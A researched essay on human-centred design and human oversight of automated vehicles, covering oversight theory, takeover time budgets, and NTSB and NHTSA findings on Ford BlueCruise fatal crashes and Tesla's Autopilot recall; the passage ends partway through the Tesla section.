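# Human-Centred AI in Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems

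## What human-centred AI asks of machines that move among people

Human-centred AI means designing automated systems around human needs, abilities and control, and testing them with the people they affect. The term covers systems ranging from chatbots to hospital software. Cars, aircraft, industrial robots and driverless taxis are harder cases than most because they are heavy, share space with people, and can within seconds injure someone who never chose to use them.

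Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, asks developers to build AI both for people and with them, so that it extends what people can do and neither harms nor replaces them. A driverless taxi is hard to reconcile with the last requirement, because it is designed to replace the driver. But it also affects passengers, cyclists and other motorists, and may serve them well or badly. It therefore matters which people the designers of a moving machine considered, and what each of those people can still do when something goes wrong.

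### From human factors to human-centred design

The idea of designing machines around people is older than AI. According to Xu, engineers before the Second World War relied on the operator's skill and training to make a machine work. After the war, designers began to change the machine's displays and controls to suit the operator. This work is part of human factors, also called ergonomics, the study of how people interact with the other parts of a system. In the 1980s, personal computers designed mostly for experts reached non-experts, and researchers such as Donald Norman responded with human-centred design.

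The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later turned this into a standard, ISO 13407, which it then replaced with ISO 9241-210. The current edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2025, defines human-centred design as making interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying human factors knowledge. Under its six principles, designers should work from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and surroundings, involve users throughout, let evaluation with users drive the design, repeat the cycle, cover the whole experience of use, and include several disciplines in the team.

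In a note to the definition, ISO explains that it chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" because the standard also covers effects on people who are not users, such as a cyclist beside a driverless car. However, the standard does not cover health and safety in detail. It gives designers a process for finding out what people need, but no test of whether anyone can stop the machine before it hits something.

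### Two axes in place of one

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, carried this tradition into AI with a framework that others in the field still debate. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) starts from a list of ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, ranging from full human control to full computer autonomy. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control, and the designer can only choose a point between the two extremes. Later researchers split automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), but in Shneiderman's view full automation was still the implied goal. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

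Shneiderman replaces the single scale between human control and computer automation with two separate axes, so a design can score high on both. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines have little of either. Bicycles and pianos give a great deal of control with little automation, and people like them for that. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers are highly automated and leave the person almost no control. Shneiderman argues that most designers should aim for systems that are high in both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and aperture and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user frames the picture and can touch the screen to move the focus.

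The most detailed example is a hospital pump for pain medicine. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose. A more automated pump sets the dose using body sensors, which cannot measure the patient's pain. A third version gives the patient a trigger, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred version keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to set a suitable dose, explains the limits to the patient, and connects hundreds of pumps to a control centre where staff watch for failures.

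Shneiderman does not intend "high human control" to be unlimited. He warns equally against excessive automation, with the Boeing 737 MAX as the leading example, and excessive human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes. One safeguard against such mistakes is a lockout that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear registers that the aircraft is on the ground. Shneiderman wants people to be able to override machines, and machines to be able to override people.

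The claim that a machine can combine high automation with high human control is convincing for cameras and lifts, but these are easy cases. The photographer and the camera control different things, and a slow decision means a missed picture at worst. A lift runs in a shaft, where little unexpected can happen. Shneiderman rates the self-driving cars of 2020 as high in automation and inadequate in human control, and gives 2040 as a date by which cars could have high levels of both. But Shneiderman leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to later work, so nobody can check a carmaker's assertion that its vehicle has achieved this. Shneiderman also concedes that for airbags and similar systems there is "no time for human intervention or control", so their safety has to come from careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

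### The driving levels

Shneiderman also objects to the car industry's scale of driving automation. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes it jointly with ISO, and the current version is *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). Level 0 is no driving automation. Level 1 helps with either steering or speed. Level 2, partial driving automation, controls both, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at any moment. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task without a driver supervising, though Levels 3 and 4 operate only within stated conditions. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system reaches its limits. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which means bringing a vehicle that cannot continue to a stable stop. The level applies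 to the feature engaged, so a car can change level during a trip. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is near and the driver has not responded enough, falls outside the levels because it acts only for a moment.

Shneiderman calls this scale misleading because it treats more automation as less human control. A more important weakness for safety is that ISO and SAE define each level by the role a person is expected to play, regardless of what that person does. A driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver, so the level shows who should be watching but not whether anyone is. ISO and SAE have listed the 2021 text for revision.

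### When there is no time to share control

In *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023) see an "inherent conflict" between giving a person control and building a machine that largely controls itself, and they reject the idea that good design removes it. In practice, they argue, combining high human control with high automation means that a person watches the automation and occasionally corrects it. People do this badly because they get bored, tired and distracted, they lose track of the situation, and their skills fade. In their example, a driver taking over from a highly automated car has a few seconds to turn back to the road, work out what is happening and choose the right manoeuvre, and must still know how to handle the car.

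They do not think transparency fixes the scheme either. A system may explain itself well afterwards, but a full explanation during the event would overwhelm the person receiving it, who would then take the blame without having had real control. They propose treating highly automated machines as counterparts with which people negotiate, rather than as tools that people handle directly.

That proposal is part of a long debate over whether AI should be a tool or a teammate. Shneiderman insists that it should be a tool. Angelique Taylor, who designs hospital robots, reviewed his later book in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She finds his view too narrow because some robots do physical work that people cannot. Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator as long as a human keeps the final authority. The debate seems less pressing for machines on the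 road than for office software, since neither label helps when a car is two seconds from a pedestrian.

The objection about time is much stronger, but it does not refute Shneiderman in every case. People can still control thermostats and the slow decisions about a moving machine, such as where it should go. Shneiderman's remarks on airbags already concede that some systems must act too fast for human control. The remaining dispute is about cases in between, such as a car at motorway speed, which runs by itself for long stretches, as a lift does, and then may need help almost as quickly as an airbag has to fire.

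### Occasional intervention: the parking car

Another option is to give up continuous control. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people will soon live with too many automated processes to watch each one. If a system needs constant correction, its owner should replace or reconfigure it. People need the ability to step in occasionally. Broadly, an intervention is any human action that changes what an automated system is doing, from pausing it to taking over. Herrmann's narrower definition also requires that the change be temporary, that the automation resume afterwards, and that the person be able to see that it has.

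Herrmann's main example, which he first worked out with Albrecht Schmidt, is a car parking itself. In an ordinary car, the driver checks and corrects the manoeuvre every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking, the driver only picks the space and starts the process. If a group of preschool children comes along, the driver pauses the car and lets it carry on once they have passed. This is the lightest kind of intervention, because the driver only has to plan when to resume.

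Suppose that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver could take the wheel and park by hand. She could also let the car keep driving and stand between it and the tree, which Herrmann calls brave, so that its sensors register an obstacle and it changes direction sooner. She could change a threshold for this manoeuvre only, so that the car turns back farther from whatever is in front of it. Or she could let it do everything except change direction, which she would trigger with a button. These options change what the car senses, how it decides or what it does. To choose well, she needs to know why the car failed to account for the tree, because a dirty camera calls for a different remedy from software with no representation of tree roots.

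Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. The first four, from least effort to most, are pausing, taking over manually, changing a setting for the current case, and changing a setting as an experiment and watching the result. The top two are changes that take effect later and changes to several linked processes that have side effects on one another. These two suit a garden watering system or a smart home better than a moving vehicle.

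An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine when there is danger, but restarting afterwards can be slow and costly, so people hesitate to press it. Herrmann describes lorry drivers whose braking assistant reacts needlessly when cars cut in from a slip road. Some of them switch the assistant off and then forget to switch it on again. They would not have to remember if a button suspended the assistant for a set time and signalled when it came back on. If drivers pressed the button at every slip road, that would be a reason to change the assistant permanently.

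This design advice is sensible but has not yet been tested. Herrmann derives the six levels from a theory of how people plan actions, says that no complete intervention interface is available to study yet, and expects laboratory tests to be difficult because the situations that call for intervention are rare and unforeseen. The parking example is also an easy case, because the car is slow, the tree doesn't move and pausing is harmless. Pausing on a motorway is dangerous. Most importantly, the children in the example are safe because the driver happened to be looking.

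### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, considered whether operators in process plants and on flight decks would be watching when the automation failed. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate, often the hardest ones. These tasks amount to monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

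Manual skill decays without use, especially the judgement of how much to do and when. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to make repeated corrections. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal running. They also need to understand the current situation, which takes time. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once must act with very little of this understanding.

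People also struggle to monitor automation. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 showed that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice when it fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more data than a person can, no person can check its decisions as they happen.

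Bainbridge concludes from this that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) connects this worry to what the researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum. The more reliable automation becomes, the less attention people pay to it and the less able they are to step in. Part of the problem is overreliance, which means trusting automation more than its reliability warrants and so checking it too little.

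Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, many of them from control rooms, and motorists differ from plant operators in ways that mostly make things worse for the motorist. Airlines can train pilots in simulators, for example, but someone who buys a car with partial automation usually gets only a manual. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply Bainbridge's idea to the human factors profession itself, arguing that its usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can enlarge the problem they were meant to reduce.

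### What counts as human oversight

Organisations still assign people to watch automated systems, and in some places the law requires it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight, in short, as assigned human work of monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. The word "assigned" excludes a bystander who happens to notice something, since an overseer has the job, the training and the authority. By this definition, oversight succeeds only if harm becomes rarer or milder, so having a person in the seat or a stop button on the wall is not enough.

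Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as when a car prompts its driver to steer through roadworks. *Error detection* is harder because the system may give no warning. The driver has to notice unaided that the car is heading for a barrier and decide to overrule it. *Synergy* requires people to step in when the machine is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that the pair does better than either would alone. People can also add risks, so a driver who brakes for no reason counts against synergy. Experiments are needed to establish whether supervisors meet this standard.

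Oversight is a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then watches the effect. To monitor, the overseer needs access to the relevant signs and must notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness, and an action that would help in the circumstances. Where these conditions are missing, Gaube and colleagues warn, oversight creates an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

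They also describe slower layers of oversight. For example, engineers can study weeks of driving data and then change the software, without having to make decisions in seconds. People may do the most good with fast machines through this slower work, although the changes come too late to help those in the crash that produced the data.

### The time budget

For the person who has to act during the event, most of this comes down to arithmetic. An override works only if

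time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to respond < time to harm.

The time available to respond starts running when the danger begins to develop, whether or not anyone can see it. If the sign of trouble is hidden, there is no upper limit on how long a person may take to notice it, and even an excellent brake pedal will not help. Responding in time is also only a minimum requirement, since a person can act in time and still do the wrong thing.

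Saghafian and colleagues, citing a 2019 review of automated driving, report that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over a car. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 750 metres in that time. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl put the time available in a takeover at a few seconds. If both figures are roughly right, a distracted driver will take over far too late, and a clearer dashboard will not fix that. A driver who is already watching the road needs far less time, which is the argument for requiring drivers to watch. However, Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention gives reason to doubt that they will keep it up.

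Designers can shorten the time a person needs to respond by providing early warnings, one obvious control and a well-practised response. They can also lengthen the time available by lowering the machine's speed and keeping it farther from people. Herrmann's parking car does well mainly because it moves slowly. At 5 kilometres per hour it needs about seven seconds to cover ten metres, whereas at 100 it would need about a third of a second.

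Bainbridge had already set out a rule for industrial plants. An operator can handle the shutdown if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If the failure unfolds within a few seconds, the plant must have a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When a failure unfolds at a speed between these two, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. If those responses involve more actions than the time allows, the machine has to perform some of them.

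### Four questions for any case

*What could the person see?* This question covers the road or the factory floor and the state of the machine, including whether the automation was on, what it had detected and what it was about to do. It also covers whether the person knew that the function existed.

*Could they act in time?* Answering this means applying the time budget with the times that real people need, which can't be inferred from a manual's description of a driver who is always attentive.

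Sooner or later, an automated vehicle will need someone to act and nobody will. A Level 4 vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition without help. At Level 3, ISO and SAE recognise that a driver may fail to respond, and they give stopping in lane as an example of what the car might then do. Stopping in lane protects people better on an empty street than on a busy motorway.

Determining whether a safeguard changed harm requires comparing crashes or injuries with and without it, over the same amount of exposure. Counts of alerts, takeovers or stops are not enough. More takeovers, for example, may mean that drivers are catching more of the machine's errors or that the machine is making more errors.

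## Ford BlueCruise: drivers asked to supervise a hands-free car

BlueCruise is Ford's partial driving automation system (Level 2). It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways, but they must still watch the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E electric cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph (about 113 km/h) in crashes eight days apart, killing three people. The cars' recorders showed no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the system before either impact.

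In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed both crashes from the cars' data, police footage and physical evidence. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has the power to regulate carmakers.

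### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic, with a system that steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver has to do everything else, including spotting hazards that the car misses. Hands-free mode works only on motorways that Ford has mapped and approved, and only up to 80 mph. On most other roads with clear lane markings, drivers can use a version that requires hands on the wheel and works at up to 113 mph.

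Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that drivers can switch off while still using BlueCruise. Neither driver in these crashes had switched it off.

Because drivers can take their hands off the wheel, Ford needs another way to check that they are supervising. It uses a driver monitoring system, meaning sensors and software that assess whether a driver is attentive and issue alerts if not. In the Mach-E, a camera on top of the steering column tracks the direction of the driver's eyes and head. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, central screen, instrument panel or footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when the zone is the windscreen. Ford did not design the system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

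The system issues a first alert after the driver has looked away from the windscreen for five continuous seconds. This is a visual message with a chime, unless the driver is looking at the instrument panel, in which case a visual message appears there first and a message with a chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

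This sequence is designed for a driver who never responds. It works much less well for one who keeps glancing up, because any forward gaze of at least 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer.

The timer starts when a driver looks away from the windscreen, for example to read a map on the central screen, and triggers an alert after five seconds. If he looks up for a fifth of a second before then, the timer returns to zero. He can repeat this for as long as he likes, because the timer does not add up time across glances. At the extreme, a driver who alternated 4.8 seconds looking away with 0.2 seconds looking ahead would have his eyes off the road 96 per cent of the time and get no alert.

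### San Antonio: the driver who kept glancing at the screen

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. His Mach-E was travelling in the centre lane at 74.7 mph, above the 70 mph limit. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane.

The stopped Honda was fairly easy to see for a hazard at night. The weather was clear, street lamps lit the road, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The road was straight for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), which gave the Ford driver a clear view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver, whose blood alcohol was probably close to four times the Texas legal limit. Intoxication may be why he had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the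 reason.

The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and police found no sign that he was intoxicated. The monitoring system had alerted him twice for looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. It also recorded where he looked during the last five seconds. The distances below are calculated from his speed, which was almost constant.

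| Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda when the glance began |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 167 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 120 metres |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 107 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 53 metres |
| Central screen | 1.0 second | 40 metres |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 metres |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second out of the five, in three glances. Each glance was long enough to reset the timer, so the car gave no alert during that time. A separate measure, based on the pattern of his gaze over time, also classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

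These glances came late for a car travelling at 74.7 mph, which covers about 100 metres in three seconds. A simulator study cited by the NTSB (Horrey and Wickens, 2007) found that drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard. The car would travel 67 metres in that time. Under the NTSB's assumptions about braking force, it would need roughly another 64 metres to stop with hard braking on a dry road. To stop in time, a driver responding at that pace would have to notice the Honda from about 130 metres away, which is nearly four seconds at 74.7 mph.

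A driver who was watching the road would have had eight seconds to spare. This driver's first recorded look at the road began 120 metres from the Honda, slightly too late to stop but early enough to change lanes or hit the car much more slowly. At his second look he was 53 metres away and would have reached the Honda before he could respond. He also had only a fraction of a second to recognise that the car ahead was stationary, which he had no reason to expect on a quiet motorway.

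The second alert, however, came in time, eight seconds before impact, when the Ford was still about 270 metres from the Honda. If the driver had looked up then and kept watching the road, he would very probably have seen the car. But a glance was enough to clear the alert, and he was looking at the screen again by the time the five-second record began.

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, already has stricter rules. It expects a warning after three seconds of looking away, and also when shorter glances add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The driver must look ahead for two full seconds to reset that count. Under these rules, the San Antonio driver would have had his last warning at least two seconds sooner, and looking ahead for a fifth of a second would not have reset the count. The NTSB puts his total time looking away at 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30, although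 this includes several seconds from just before that period. Two unbroken seconds of looking down the straight, lit road would have given him a much better chance, but nobody can know whether he would have obeyed a stricter system, since he had already gone back to the screen after two alerts.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, probably on a phone

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E was travelling north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford struck the Elantra from behind as its driver was getting out and the Prius driver was standing beside it. Both men died. The impact also pushed their cars into a passing Toyota Corolla, whose driver was unhurt.

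This hazard was harder to see. The Elantra stood between two street lamps and had little direct light on it. The curve and crest of the road left at least 524 feet (160 metres) of clear view, or about five seconds at the Ford's speed. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash and may have hidden them for part of that time. At 45 mph, the driver would have had almost eight seconds over the same distance, which the NTSB considers enough for an attentive person to see the Elantra and begin to avoid it.

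The 23-year-old driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a test also found cannabis. The monitoring system alerted her 26 seconds before the crash. Throughout the last five seconds, it recorded her as looking at the road and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

However, the camera's only photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open and her forearms on the steering wheel. At the top of the picture, her left hand is holding a dark rectangular object that looks like a phone.

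A camera on the steering column can measure the angle of a driver's eyes and head, but not the distance to what she is looking at. If she holds a phone above the wheel, it is in almost the same direction as the road. Most of the phone is also outside the camera's view, so the image gives the software little sign that anything is blocking her view of the road.

In November 2024, investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Michigan. A stand-in copied the driver's posture and looked at a series of markers, then at a phone. The software correctly assigned his gaze to the instruments when he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there. But when he looked at a phone held in that position, upright or sideways, it recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

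The test used a single stand-in, three inches taller than the driver in the crash. Investigators also never got access to the data on her phone, so the NTSB calls phone use likely, not certain. But the test shows that she could have used a phone this way without setting off an alert. Even a camera that detected the phone would not have detected the alcohol, because a drunk driver can look straight at a stopped car and fail to react.

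### Why the cars did not slow down by themselves

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that was already stationary when the car's sensors first detected it, as in both crashes. This exclusion does not cover a car that brakes to a halt while the Ford is following it.

Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design because of false alarms. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up signs, overpasses and bridge supports, which the system can mistake for stopped vehicles. At higher speeds the car has to identify objects from farther away, where such mistakes are more likely. If the cruise control brakes hard for an overpass, it endangers the traffic behind. Ford says its way of balancing these risks is consistent with the rest of the industry.

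The worry about false braking is reasonable, and annoyed drivers may switch a system off, as Herrmann's lorry drivers did with an overcautious braking assistant. But the driver's attention matters more if the cruise control cannot safely respond to stopped vehicles, and Ford still allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle, and both Fords were travelling in that range. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a system for avoiding crashes, but it did not mention the 65 mph cut-off, so even a careful reader would not have known about it.

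Limiting hands-free mode to 65 mph would have closed this gap, but even at lower speeds, the cruise control brakes only if the sensors identify the object as a hazard.

The remaining safeguard, automatic emergency braking, nominally worked at any speed above 3 mph. It would brake only if the combined radar and camera data produced a confidence score of five out of five, the highest possible. In Philadelphia, the combined system registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help, and the data do not show whether it sounded. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored this information failed to record the crash.

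Ford told investigators that it would not expect current radar-and-camera systems to brake for a stopped vehicle at high speed at night. The Mach-E had done well in safety organisations' braking tests, but the tests with a stopped car went no faster than about 50 mph. Emergency braking prevents many ordinary rear-end collisions, but neither driver could count on it in these crashes. A new US standard, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, will require emergency braking to avoid stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph, including in the dark, and to at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph.

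### How the NTSB divided the causes

The NTSB does not assign blame or give percentages. It names a probable cause for each crash and then lists what contributed.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, as a result of overreliance on the automation | The driver did not respond because of alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, as a result of overreliance on the automation and misuse of it |
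| Contribution of people | The Honda had stopped in a traffic lane, perhaps because its driver was drunk | The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit |
| Contribution of design | The automation, including emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the Honda | Ford had not properly integrated its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise |

BlueCruise does not require drivers to use the speed-limiting function, a version of cruise control that reads speed signs and map data and adjusts the car's speed to the limit. Drivers can set the function to at most 20 mph over the limit. The Ford in Philadelphia was going faster than that, so the NTSB inferred that the function was off. Even if it had been on, it could have allowed 65 mph in a 45 mph zone.

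Neither statement of cause mentions the monitoring system. In separate findings, the NTSB says that Ford's resettable timer does not effectively counter distraction and that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without an alert. Putting the driver first makes sense for Philadelphia, because she was drunk and speeding and would have been dangerous in any car. It is less convincing for San Antonio. That driver was sober and only slightly over the speed limit, and his overreliance was what Bainbridge's work on monitoring would predict. The NTSB writes that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation and that warnings do little to keep them attentive. It prefers designs that keep drivers involved, for example by letting them share the steering.

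Ford was not unusually careless in designing BlueCruise. Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had both rated the system favourably against its competitors. The NTSB considers its camera an improvement on systems that only check for hands on the wheel, and credits Ford with restricting hands-free mode to approved roads.

### Crashes that the carmaker did not know about

Two crashes cannot show whether BlueCruise makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The partial automation did not lower crash rates. The study covered older models from other makers, so the result may not apply to BlueCruise, but it gives no reason to assume a benefit that would offset the risk of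 distraction.

The official crash reports are little help because carmakers can report only the crashes they hear about. NHTSA requires them to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The data its cars sent back did not include whether the airbags had gone off.

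Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford submitted 35 crash reports and Tesla submitted 2,439. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars transmitted, so the gap is very weak evidence of which system is safer. The NTSB also concludes that many crashes are probably missing from the database.

### The recommendations and the replies

The NTSB made six new recommendations in March 2026, including two for Ford that cover its new vehicles but not those it has already sold. It asked Ford to build driver monitoring that adds up short glances over time, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object in front of the road, and alerts drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to reduce how far the cruise control can exceed the speed limit.

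Three of the NTSB's recommendations are for NHTSA. It should require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, require these cars to record what the automation was doing, and make sure carmakers automatically hear of serious crashes. In the last recommendation, the NTSB asks the Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds that match what a system can handle. The NTSB also repeated an earlier call for technology that stops drunk people from driving. NHTSA missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule on this.

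"We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology," NTSB Chair Jennifer Homendy said in a statement released with the board's findings (NTSB, 2026).

In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". She called alcohol a key factor "in these incidents" and said that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. Her claim about defects is true only in a narrow sense, because the NTSB found no mechanical fault in either car but found several deficiencies in how Ford had designed BlueCruise to work. As for alcohol, the drunk driver in the San Antonio crash was in the Honda. In a more exact statement, reported by David Shepardson, Ford said that the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

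NHTSA had opened its own preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in April 2024, covering Mach-Es from the 2021 to 2024 model years, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis. Graham Hope of IoT World Today reported that the analysis covered about 129,000 cars and could lead to a recall. By then the agency had concluded that the system's difficulty detecting stationary vehicles at high speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the collisions and in several similar near misses.

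In June 2025, NHTSA told Ford that it knew of four frontal collisions, two of them fatal, and asked for details of the system (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025). Ford replied in August and later amended some of its answers. After the NTSB's hearing in March 2026, CBT News reported that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending and would review the recommendations.

The NTSB first asked NHTSA for driver-monitoring performance standards in 2020, and in November 2025 NHTSA was still presenting early research results. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and set July 2026 as the date for extending the rule to every new car.

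## Tesla Autopilot: what changed after attention checks were tightened

The NTSB wants Ford to monitor drivers more strictly because it expects this to make them pay more attention. Tesla has already tried something similar. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its partial driving automation system (Level 2), did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall was a software update that tightened the checks on drivers. If weak checks had been the problem, drivers should have behaved differently afterwards and crashed less.

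### What NHTSA found before the recall

Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. From June 2022 to April 2024, NHTSA investigated Autopilot (file EA22002) and reviewed 956 crashes in which it was allegedly on. According to the closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators set aside 489 of these, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road. In 111, the driver's steering had switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car left the road with the cruise control still running.

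The frontal crashes were the worst, killing 14 people and injuring 49. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could work this out. The driver would have had at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with at least ten, and less than two seconds in only eight. Five seconds is usually enough. The San Antonio driver, for example, would have needed a little under four to stop.

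Among 135 incidents with usable data, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78 per cent did not steer or steered just as late. These percentages are weak evidence of how Autopilot drivers respond in general, because the data exclude drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash. NHTSA also found that the drivers who crashed had been satisfying Tesla's attention checks, so the car had counted them as engaged.

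NHTSA compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak checks on the driver with a permissive system. When a driver tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests the driver is not in control. It concluded that drivers expected more of the system than it could do, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

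### What the recall changed

Tesla's recall, numbered 23V838, had five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer had switched off | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting on, steering by hand cancels the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers could use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other traffic controls |
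| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts were small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

These changes did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The first worked only if drivers found a menu and chose the safer setting, and they could switch it off again, which NHTSA's testers did while the car was moving. The second made the checks stricter near traffic lights but did not confine the system to motorways, a limit Ford places on its hands-free driving.

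Tesla had installed the update in nearly all of the cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) by the start of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

### Twenty crashes and an unanswered query

On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons: cars with the update had crashed, the agency's early tests had raised concerns, and part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse. Tesla had also released other updates for related problems, including crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

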